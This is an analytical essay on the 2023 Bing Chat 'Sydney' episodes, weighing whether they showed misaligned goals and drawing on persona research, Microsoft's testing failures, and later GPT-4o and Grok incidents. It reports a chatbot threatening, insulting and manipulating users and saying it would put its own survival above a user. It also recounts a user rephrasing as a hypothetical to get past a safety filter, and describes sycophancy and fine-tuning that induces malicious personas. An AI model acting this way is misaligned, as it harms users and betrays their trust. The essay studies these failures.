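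Sydney may have contributed to the rise in public worry, but there's no way to tell how much. To measure its effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in early February and early March, and to find out which respondents had heard about the conversations. Even then, people who followed the story probably differed from other respondents to begin with. ChatGPT certainly had the greater reach. In March 2023, 58% of American adults told Pew that they had heard of it, while Bing Chat had only about a million testers worldwide. But Roose's column could still have frightened newspaper readers who never used Bing Chat.

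Tegmark credited his own letter with shifting public opinion. He told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He had a stake in that claim, and few pollsters had reason to ask about a pause before the letter.

Public worry about AI has lasted much longer than the news about Sydney. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, more than two years after Microsoft restricted the chatbot. By then most people had plenty of newer reasons to worry, and many had used AI themselves, though a frightening first impression can last.

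## Were the episodes misread as evidence of misalignment?

The episodes were partly misread. They are strong evidence that Bing Chat's behaviour was misaligned, since Microsoft clearly didn't want its search engine to threaten people, but weak evidence that the model had misaligned lasting goals. People who thought the alarm was a mistake argued that users had provoked the chatbot, that it was playing a character, that people mostly shared the threatening replies, that Microsoft had rushed the training, and that the chatbot couldn't have carried out a threat. Some of these arguments seriously weaken the case for misaligned goals, but none of them makes the behaviour acceptable.

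### "The users provoked it"

One commenter on Hubinger's post found most failures of this kind "extraordinarily cheesy", because a person had usually worked hard to produce them. The commenter complained that nobody expects other tools to resist misuse that well. Roose's conversation is the best place to check whether the user worked to produce the failure, because the New York Times printed all of it.

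Roose began by asking Bing Chat about its name, codename and rules. It refused to show him the rules and wrote that it didn't want to change any of them. He then explained Jung's idea of a shadow self and asked what Bing Chat's was like. It looked the idea up, replied that it was "just a chat mode" with nothing to repress, and then speculated that it might have a shadow self. He asked it to "tap into that feeling" and be as unfiltered as possible. It wrote its famous list of wishes, such as being free and being alive, only after he asked this. People who saw only the list missed the opening warning that this was "not the real me", and missed that Bing Chat was describing what a shadow self would feel if it had one.

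Kevin Roose praised Bing Chat for being vulnerable and asked which destructive acts its shadow self would enjoy. The safety filter deleted the answer, and Bing Chat asked to talk about something else. Roose asked again, this time as a hypothetical, and it listed six acts, from wiping Bing's data to tricking users into doing dangerous things. When he asked for something darker, the filter deleted the answer again, and Bing Chat wrote that it didn't want to go on. He asked it to continue "as a friend". It called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone. In this part of the conversation, Bing Chat kept trying to stop while Roose pressed it for dark material, which is nearly the opposite of Sydney's reputation.

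Roose apologised, they agreed to be friends, and he asked about the people who had built Sydney. It made up three of them, Alice, Bob and Carol, and gave them surnames and hobbies. When Roose couldn't find the names on the companies' websites, Sydney said its makers hid their real names from it. Roose said this was unfair, asked how Sydney felt, and suggested that its makers were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them. By then the conversation had most of the elements of a story about a lonely machine, its cruel makers and one sympathetic human.

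Bing Chat had been ending its replies with questions, and it asked whether he believed, trusted and liked it. He replied that he trusted and liked it. It called him one of its favourite users and offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He chose the secret and asked for one it had never told anyone. After a long build-up, it said that it was Sydney and was in love with him.

Roose's column says this declaration came "out of nowhere", which is too strong. He had offered friendship and trust and then asked for a secret, and in human writing, a confession of love often follows such an exchange. But he hadn't flirted or asked for love, and he soon tried to change the subject, first to Sydney's new responsibilities at Bing, then to films, then to programming languages. Each time, the reply came back to love. Sydney wrote, for example, that it knew Python, C++ and Java, but not the language of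 love. Only his request for help with a rake got a normal answer. After that, he partly reopened the subject himself. When Sydney asked whether he wanted to talk about something else, he replied that he had the feeling Sydney did.

The other main episodes involved less steering. This table puts the episodes in rough order, starting with the least steering:

| Episode | What the user did beforehand | How far the user steered |
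|---|---|---|
| *Avatar* argument | Asked for film times, then corrected the date | Very little |
| Refusal to translate a tweet | Asked for a translation, after cutting out the mention of Bing Chat | A little |
| Insults to O'Brien | Asked about its past mistakes | Some |
| Declaration of love to Roose | Offered friendship and trust, asked for a secret | Quite far, but not towards love |
| Threat to von Hagen | Published its rules, then asked whether they mattered more than his safety | Quite far |
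| Dark wishes told to Roose | Asked repeatedly for its darkest fantasies | Very far |

Mikhail Parakhin, a senior manager on the Bing team, gave a more technical version of the argument on Twitter. He said that in long chats the model mixed up who had written what. If a user kept writing rude things, it began to predict the user's next message instead of replying to the last one, so its own messages became rude too. This could explain some of the quarrels, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot declared its love to Roose, who had not declared any to it.

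The best reply is that the same provocation affected other chatbots much less. Another commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that people were poking Bing Chat rather than programming it. Similar messages wouldn't have made ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude hostile, and users generally had to ask them to play an evil character. Some people provoked Bing Chat by accident. One user had tried it only about four times when it became defensive over a harmless question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Another called it "kiddo", meaning to be nice, and "it still got cranky".

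So provocation is a poor excuse for the behaviour, especially in a public product, because users will sometimes be rude and will often get dates wrong. It is a better answer to the claim about the model's goals. Roose had asked for the wishes that frightened so many readers, so they reveal almost nothing about what the model was aiming at. The declaration of love is better evidence, since it continued for much of an hour although he wanted it to stop, but nothing suggests that it outlasted the conversation.

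### "It was only playing a character"

Roose suggested in his column that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Three months later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a general account of this kind in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* and applied it to Bing Chat. In their account, a company's instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that assistant would. But the description is short, and the conversation adds to it or overrides it as it grows, so a user can move the model into a very different role without meaning to. The training text contains many such roles, including rejected lovers and AIs that attack people to protect themselves.

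They compare this to a guessing game. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object and then question it about the object, it gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without first picking an object and remembering it as a person would. If you regenerate the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In their view, characters work similarly. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation, and each new line rules some out. Alice, Bob and Carol were probably invented on the spot in this way.

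Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a language model has no true voice beneath the characters it plays, and that "it is role-play all the way down". Bing Chat told von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his. People write such things when they feel threatened, so a model trained on their writing will produce them too, whether or not it has anything to preserve. This is a strong argument against the popular idea that users had got past the polite assistant and met the real Sydney.

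The best reply is that a character can be a lasting part of how a model works, and can do harm, without any hidden self behind it. This was mostly speculation in 2023, but researchers have since examined characters inside models, beginning with the discovery of emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of such answers in the original experiment at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Presenting nearly identical code as material for a security course largely removed the effect, so the model seems to have learned something from what the code implied about its author.

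In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields and fine-tuned copies of the model, each on wrong answers in a single field. When they asked a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, its ideas included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

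They then split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each active for a particular kind of text, and narrowed these down to ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the retrained copies. Training on only 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

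Later work traced these characters back to human writing, much as Shanahan and colleagues had supposed. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four openly available models and found that turning up a single feature could cause up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the sources of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that, in one open model, four unrelated kinds of harmful training drew on a shared core that was already there before fine-tuning.

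A model's description of itself is a poor guide to which persona it has adopted. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad material. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned. That should make people warier of both Sydney's confessions and the polite assurances Bing Chat gave before and after them.

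All these researchers had retrained their models on bad material, and Microsoft presumably hadn't. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Roose's situation because it studies models that change character during an ordinary conversation. It extends earlier work on "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The team had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant, which gave the team a scale for tracking how far a model moved away from the assistant during a conversation.

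The researchers then had other AI systems play the user in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing. They drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI, even though no one was trying to trick them. Drift typically followed messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature or describe its experience, and Roose had spent an hour asking Bing Chat mostly about these subjects. How-to questions kept the models in their usual role, and Roose's request for help buying a rake had roughly the same effect on Bing Chat.

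Models that had drifted further from the assistant persona were more likely to answer harmful requests, although the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues limited how far two of the models could drift, which cut harmful answers to one type of jailbreak by nearly 60% without making the models worse at other tasks.

The study doesn't match the Sydney episodes perfectly. A model's position in the study depended mostly on the user's latest message, but Bing Chat kept writing about love even when Roose asked about programming languages. The study's users were simulated, and its models were much less capable than the leading ones of the time. The study shows that an ordinary conversation can produce this kind of change, but it can't prove that Roose's did.

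The closest parallel to the *Avatar* argument is an experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice. In test conversations, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user turned rude and never when the user stayed polite. A copy trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

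None of the characters in *Story Imprinting* was an AI. The model was more likely to copy characters who resembled a helpful assistant. In another test, helpful characters talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, and the model more often talked about bees. So stories about nice people who turn nasty when insulted may influence a chatbot more than films about killer robots do. Bing Chat insulted people openly, and they posted screenshots. The characters in *Story Imprinting* stay friendly while giving bad advice, and a user who got such advice from a chatbot might never notice.

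If Sydney was only a character, the threats didn't reveal a secret plotter, but that offers little comfort about behaviour, because users deal with the character. It also considerably weakens any single conversation as evidence about the model's goals. But there is less difference between a character and a goal if a character with fixed aims takes over a model in every conversation, and research since 2025 suggests that this could happen. Nobody has shown that it happened to Bing Chat, whose Sydney character usually disappeared when the user cleared the chat.

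### "People only posted the threats"

Hubinger's collection contains many more threats than a fair sample of Bing Chat's failures would have, as a commenter pointed out to him at the time. Most of the output Microsoft didn't want was probably ordinary fabrication, such as made-up sources, and picking out the hostile replies encouraged readers to see malice in an unreliable product. Hubinger still thought the hostility mattered more. The commenter disagreed, arguing that Microsoft had more to fear from someone who believed a false statement, lost money as a result and sued.

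Hubinger had the stronger argument, at least about behaviour. ChatGPT had far more users, who also enjoyed posting its strangest replies, but threats were very hard to get from it. If selective posting were the whole explanation, ChatGPT's users should have produced many more threats than Bing's few early testers did. Selective posting makes it hard to tell how common the threats were, but it can't explain why Bing made them and ChatGPT hardly ever did.

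Selection is a bigger problem for the claim about goals. Sydney seemed like a person partly because its character was so similar across screenshots, but people who had heard what Sydney was like went looking for that character and shared what they found. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he started his conversation because he had seen screenshots of other people testing the chatbot's limits.

When a user asked about Sydney, Bing Chat might also search the web, find posts about Sydney's wildest replies, and add them to the text it was continuing. Branwen pointed out this loop in February and thought it might strengthen the character as the coverage grew. Similar conversations are therefore weaker evidence of a stable personality than they would be if they were independent. The loop can't have created the character from nothing, though, because the *Avatar* argument came before most of the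 coverage.

### "Microsoft rushed the training"

Branwen gave the most detailed ordinary explanation of Sydney in the discussion under Hubinger's post. He proposed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early GPT-4 without the human ratings and training code that had made ChatGPT well behaved. In his account, ChatGPT was suddenly famous and Microsoft wanted to beat Google to a chatbot for search, so it skipped RLHF and used the quicker method of fine-tuning the model on sample dialogues, perhaps including some from its older chatbots.

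Fine-tuning on sample dialogues teaches a model to imitate good conversations. Few of the samples show how to recover from a bad one, so each odd reply makes the next one odder. RLHF instead trains the model on its own replies, so it can also penalise the hostile or repetitive ones. This would explain why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after a strange exchange, while Bing Chat got stranger. It would also explain why clearing the chat after five turns worked so well.

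Several facts support the theory:

- Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4. An anonymous tip had briefly made Branwen doubt this part.
- Bing Chat was very repetitive, as models without RLHF often are. In Roose's transcript, more than a dozen replies end with the same three questions about whether he believes, trusts and likes it.
- There was little time between the launches of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, although Microsoft's chief executive had seen the model the previous summer.
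- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, described the preparations at the launch. They included fine-tuning, automatic labelling of bad replies, and a simulator in which the model played hostile users in thousands of conversations. She didn't mention RLHF.
- In early March, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this as a sign that Microsoft had only just started to use RLHF.

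Bing Chat's quarrelsomeness was also a clue, since the Anthropic study that Hubinger relied on pointed towards sycophancy instead. A commenter who tried to reproduce that result on OpenAI's models found sycophancy in some that had been through RLHF or similar training, but in none of the base models. That fits the theory, though even Branwen doubted that anyone could measure Sydney's sycophancy from screenshots.

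Branwen later called the theory confirmed, which goes further than the evidence. The press reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training, but that could be true of a model that had already had some RLHF. Bird's account doesn't settle the matter either, because many people in the field use "fine-tuning" for any extra training, including RLHF. Parakhin's remark could mean that Microsoft had been using RLHF all along. Other explanations remain possible. One commenter suggested that Microsoft had used RLHF and simply chosen a bad personality. Another wondered whether training the chatbot to use emojis had made it write like someone who uses them constantly. Bing Chat probably had much less RLHF than ChatGPT, but it is still uncertain whether it had none.

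Even if Branwen was completely right that rushed training caused the behaviour, it was still misaligned. The argument is much stronger against the claim about goals, because rushed training is an ordinary cause that would lead to the same threats.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 badly trained chatbots are deeply misaligned, with lasting hostile aims, and the other 80 are rushed but fixable. Without further information, any one of them has a 20% chance of being deeply misaligned. Now suppose that 90% of the deeply misaligned chatbots and 80% of the rushed ones threaten users in their first weeks. That makes 18 deeply misaligned chatbots and 64 rushed ones that make threats, so the chance that a threatening chatbot is deeply misaligned is 18 out of 82, or about 22%. In this example, the threats raise the estimate by only about two percentage points, however frightening they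 are.

The result depends heavily on how often rushed chatbots make threats. If only 10% of them did, there would be 8 of them alongside the 18 deeply misaligned ones, and the chance that a threatening chatbot was deeply misaligned would rise to 69%. People who were sure that Sydney revealed hostile aims were in effect assuming that a rushed but harmless model would rarely make threats. The provocation and role-play arguments, together with Branwen's theory, give reasons to think that it often would.

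The example also leaves out well-trained chatbots, which rarely threaten anyone. Before the launch, many people would have assumed that Microsoft's chatbot was well trained. The threats were strong evidence that it wasn't, though they gave little indication of which of the two kinds of bad chatbot it was.

### "It couldn't have done anything"

Roose reassured his readers that Bing Chat could only talk about destructive acts, and Karnofsky also thought it posed no risk of a global catastrophe. They were right about the danger at the time. But alignment concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do, so a chatbot that threatens its users is misaligned in its behaviour even if it can't carry out the threats.

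A chatbot can also act by trying to persuade people. In an answer that the safety filter deleted, Bing Chat started to explain to Roose how it would hack into any system by persuading bank employees to hand over customers' data and nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes. The plan was fantasy, but Bing Chat soon spent most of an hour trying to persuade Roose that he didn't love his wife.

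Commenters on Hubinger's post argued about what a threat means when it comes from a language model that can't act on it. One wrote that a model can produce the words "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any such thinking going on inside it. This commenter argued that real murderers rarely announce their plans, so a model that writes this is probably imitating someone who isn't planning a murder. Another replied that people who aren't planning a murder are much less likely to say it than people who are. The first commenter could reasonably have answered that fictional characters often say it.

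A third commenter had a more practical objection. If a future model that can send requests to websites writes the same threat, it will choose its next step partly based on what it just wrote, and in most stories a threat leads to an attempt. Shanahan and colleagues raised the same worry about agents that can use email or a bank account. If one of them tricks you into sending it money, you lose the money even if the agent was only playing a swindler. Companies have since given their models many such tools, so this part of the reassurance did not hold for long.

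Bing Chat's inability to act mostly removes evidence about whether it had goals. If a model can act, people can watch whether it keeps working towards a threat after the conversation has moved on. Bing Chat never had that opportunity, so its failure to carry out a threat is little evidence in its favour. The closest thing to a test was the small LessWrong experiment with the film actor's name, which Bing Chat never wrote.

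## What did the episodes reveal that was worth knowing?

The Sydney episodes revealed more about the companies behind Bing Chat than about the chatbot, and those lessons hold even if the model had no goals of its own. Microsoft apparently released it after OpenAI had advised more training. Microsoft's tests missed a fault that journalists found within hours, and neither company ever fully explained it. The conversations also became possible training data for later models. The most disputed accusation is that Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without a safety review. This is probably true, though the public evidence is second-hand.

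### What Microsoft knew before the launch

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had suggested Microsoft move more slowly. Bing Chat would run on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that needed more training, and OpenAI warned that reducing "inaccurate or bizarre responses" would take time. Microsoft went ahead. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* was harsher than the Journal's account, since Microsoft may have considered the warnings before rejecting them.

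The Journal's article was about friction between Microsoft and OpenAI, partners that also competed for customers. Some Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, and salespeople from both companies sometimes pitched to the same client. Anyone at OpenAI who spoke to the Journal therefore had a motive to blame Microsoft. OpenAI's warning was also fairly mild. Every chatbot of the time gave inaccurate answers, and an executive who hears "bizarre" won't necessarily think of threats. But the warning was right, and it came from the company that had built the model.

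Microsoft had also received a user complaint about Sydney on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that this was "a useless action", that nobody would listen, and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it wrote that Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid". Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company and drew attention to the post the following February, noted that the Microsoft representative on the forum had no idea what was going on.

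Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were real, and Microsoft didn't comment on them. Gary Marcus first suspected a hoax, then decided they were real. Their date, November 2022, is good evidence that he was right. Very few people outside Microsoft knew the name Sydney then, and a forger could hardly have guessed that a chatbot of that name would insult people in the same repetitive style three months later. Microsoft did confirm that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020.

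Mikhail Parakhin, the Bing manager who had blamed long chats for the rudeness, said on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The complaint on Microsoft's own forum contradicts that. Parakhin may well have believed it, though, because a representative who didn't recognise the product probably wouldn't have known whom to tell. A single complaint among an unknown number of testers is also easy to miss.

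If the complaint never reached Parakhin's team, the Indian test was less useful than Microsoft implied when its spokeswoman told The Verge that what the company had learned there had "helped to inform" the new Bing. Microsoft hadn't originally disclosed the test. Semafor argued that sharing such basic information was the least Microsoft could do to meet its own principle of transparency, while acknowledging the company's past leadership on AI safety and ethics.

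### Did the test in India skip a safety review?

Daniel Kokotajlo made a more serious accusation in June 2024. He had forecast AI progress at OpenAI until that April, when he resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He told the New York Times about the "deployment safety board", a joint Microsoft and OpenAI committee that was supposed to review new models for major risks before either company released them.

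Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. The board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. If this is accurate, those reports, as well as the forum post, contradict Parakhin's claim of "zero negative feedback".

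Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed the account at the time. He said that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the board had approved it. The word "predecessor" is a little odd, because Microsoft has written elsewhere that it and OpenAI established the joint board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. Perhaps the committee only changed its name.

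A later account supports Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to that summary, Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. He had also told them in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders describing a bitter fight, some of whom had reasons to make Altman look bad. But this account describes the model as GPT-4, whereas Kokotajlo had reported only what some employees believed.

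The subject came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of Musk's lawyers asked an expert on nonprofit law about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without a safety review. The question shows what Musk's side alleged, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft did so.

SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, probably combines two separate complaints. It reports that Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about whether a model needed review before its launch in India. That would be stronger evidence, but the article identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, long after the Indian test. The Piedmont Exedra, covering the same day in court, describes the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo without mentioning India.

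Documents the court released earlier in 2026 don't settle the matter either. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them and found plenty of commercial pressure. In mid-January 2023, about three weeks before the Bing launch, Altman asked Satya Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". The messages GeekWire quotes are about money, computing power and who should run OpenAI, not tests in India. They also come from a partial record that Musk's side chose to support its case.

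Microsoft therefore probably tried an early GPT-4 on Indian users without the review it had agreed to, though this hasn't been proven. Nobody has shown that Gupta was talking to that model. Parakhin said that Sydney had changed gradually from Turing-Megatron, a language model Microsoft had developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, to "the best model OpenAI has produced to date", but he didn't say when the switch took place.

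Knowing which model Gupta's chatbot ran on would help explain Sydney. If it was GPT-4, the model was already hostile eleven weeks before the launch. If Shaw was right and it was a Microsoft model, two quite different models behaved alike under the same name. That would suggest the character came partly from something they shared, such as Microsoft's instructions or the sample conversations it used for training. Either way, a complaint about Sydney's behaviour was already on Microsoft's website when the company launched Bing Chat.

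### Testing for other problems

Microsoft tested Bing Chat before releasing it. It simulated hostile users and worked with OpenAI on an early red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Parakhin said his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI, which usually covers problems such as offensive or dangerous content). He called the trouble that users found "a genuine surprise".

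Testers can only catch a bad answer if somebody has thought about what one might look like. Simulating a villain who asks for help with a crime is a good way to test whether a chatbot will help criminals, but it won't show how the chatbot treats a polite person who points out that it has the wrong year. The safety filter had a similar gap. It removed a threat to Seth Lazar, and it removed some destructive fantasies from Kevin Roose's conversation but left the declaration of love there, perhaps because it was designed to detect violence.

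Microsoft may have focused too much on preventing a repeat of its previous failure. Kevin Scott, its technology chief, said on the podcast Hard Fork that the company's experience with Tay, the chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages in 2016, had spurred its work on these problems. Some of that work had apparently succeeded by 2023, since Bing Chat often refused to discuss racist topics, but it still insulted people in ways unrelated to race or sex.

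Scott told Roose that problems like these would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point about rare faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one chat in 2,000 turns hostile. A team that reads 500 chats has only a 22% chance of seeing a hostile one. A million users, far more people than any company could hire as testers, would produce about 500 hostile chats if they had one chat each.

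That argument depends on testers choosing their chats at random. Journalists who went looking for trouble found it quickly, and a few testers could have spent a week doing the same. They could have started with Gupta's complaint, which describes a chatbot that became nasty after an unflattering comparison and got worse when the user threatened to report it. The phrase "impossible to discover in the lab" also doesn't fit a problem that someone had already discovered in public.

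### An explanation that never came

Microsoft said Bing Chat misbehaved because long chats confused the model and because it sometimes copied the user's tone. This partly describes when the trouble happened, and it doesn't explain why Bing Chat became hostile so much more easily than ChatGPT, which also had long chats with rude people. The Journal's report makes insufficient training the most likely explanation, but the details are guesswork because Microsoft never published how it had trained the chatbot.

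Outsiders had poor evidence to work with, and they disagreed even about whether the leaked instructions were real. Gwern Branwen, who had proposed the rushed-training theory, considered them useless because a chatbot can invent its instructions, and because the leaks mentioned abilities that he thought Sydney couldn't have. Someone else replied that they had extracted the text many times without any web search, and that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as real instructions would.

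Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the leaked rules were genuine. But Branwen understood from Parakhin that the leaked versions lacked the sample conversations in the full instructions, so both sides of the argument over the leak were partly right. Microsoft could have settled it by publishing the full page of instructions.

Microsoft could also have told people which models it used in India, how many testers complained, whether it used RLHF before the launch, and what it changed afterwards besides the length of chats. None of that would have required the understanding of a model's inner workings that Holden Karnofsky thought developers lacked.

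Microsoft may not have been able to explain everything, however. The Journal reported that only a few teams at Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's technology, including the model's code and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most employees had to treat the models like any outside supplier's product, and some researchers complained about it. Microsoft therefore had to answer to the public for Bing Chat with limited access to the model underneath, while OpenAI, which had built the model, didn't run the product. That arrangement made strange conversations harder to investigate, and it is now very common for companies to build chatbots on someone else's model.

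### Sydney in later models

Within days of the episodes, Branwen pointed out that the publicity had given Sydney a kind of permanence. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so every article, tweet and forum comment about Sydney could teach a later model how Sydney writes. Clearing a chat removed the character for one user but left all of that text online.

*What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a 2024 follow-up since published on Branwen's website, takes its most striking examples of Sydney-like messages from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released that July. The base version is the model before Meta trained it to act as an assistant. Branwen wasn't surprised by the examples, because Meta had gathered a great deal of web text, very large models memorise well, and nobody had trained this version to hide the character. The Sydney-like messages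 from Claude 3 Opus and Copilot had sometimes been manipulative or threatening.

This is decent evidence that later models learned about Sydney, but much weaker evidence that Sydney made them behave worse. A base model will continue almost any text, so it can write as Sydney just as it can write as Sherlock Holmes. The examples are also anecdotes that people shared because they were striking. A model that threatens someone may have learned to do so from decades of fiction about hostile computers, as the original Sydney presumably did.

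Branwen expected the best commercial models to have strong Sydney personas too, but thought they would be hard to bring out. Users might need so much careful prompting that everyone would accuse them of creating the character themselves. He could be right, but this prediction is hard to test, because a failure to find Sydney fits it almost as well as a success. He was less sure how much of the original text these companies' models would take in. Many of the conversations exist only as screenshots, which a model trained purely on text can't read, and companies were increasingly training on text that other models had written.

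A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the Sydney conversations. Research on emergent misalignment makes an effect plausible, since Vetter and colleagues traced malicious characters in four models to stories about villains. But the internet has an enormous number of such stories, and Sydney was famous for only a few weeks, so its contribution may be small.

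### GPT-4o and Grok

Two failures in 2025 show how much the industry had learned. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI admitted that the chatbot had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

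In its account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release checked for it.

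That is very close to what happened with Bing Chat. People who knew the model well had concerns that were hard to quantify, the tests measured something else, and the company went ahead. The companies' later reflections were also similar. Microsoft wrote in February 2023 that it hadn't fully envisioned people using its chatbot for social entertainment. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had learned how many people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

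The explanation was much better this time, because an outsider could understand it and argue with it. OpenAI said it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Microsoft had reported near the top of its first post about Bing Chat that 71% of ratings were a thumbs up. OpenAI's explanation casts some doubt on that statistic, because people may give good ratings to a chatbot that is bad for them.

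Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, failed more crudely. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted other antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update that had reactivated some old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI said that, as a result, Grok had sometimes repeated the extremist views of the people it was replying to.

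Microsoft had given nearly the same reason in 2023, when it said that Bing Chat echoed its users' tone. Microsoft described the echoing as an unwanted side effect, whereas xAI had given written instructions for it.

xAI had also had a warning in May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them and to monitor Grok around the clock. It did publish instructions, which made the July failure much easier for outsiders to understand than Sydney had been. The monitoring was less successful. In its apology, xAI identified the instructions that had caused the trouble but said much less about why it hadn't tested the change before release.

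| | Bing Chat, February 2023 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sign of trouble | OpenAI's advice; Gupta's complaint | Expert testers' unease | A similar failure in May |
| What the company said went wrong | Long chats, and echoing the user's tone | A new reward, and no release test for sycophancy | Old instructions back in use |
| Time from release to the main fix | 10 days | 3 days until the withdrawal began | 16 hours |

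Grok also picked up a bad character from coverage of its own earlier behaviour, a clearer example of the loop Branwen had described, although it happened through search rather than training. Later that July, people asked the newest version, Grok 4, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and sometimes answered "Hitler". This time xAI itself confirmed the cause.

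### Does quick correction show that public testing works?

All three companies quickly fixed the worst of the problem, and one could reasonably see this as a success. On this view, some faults appear only when many people use a system, so a company should release it, watch for faults and fix them. Altman made this case to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI made it again in a 2025 post about safety that Fortune (2025) describes. OpenAI calls the approach "iterative deployment" and describes progress toward human-level AI as a continuous process in which the company learns from each release how to make the next one safer.

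Bing Chat upset some people in February 2023, but it doesn't seem to have done anyone serious, lasting harm, and Microsoft learned of a fault that its own tests had missed. Without a public release, the company might have discovered it later, in a more capable product with far more users.

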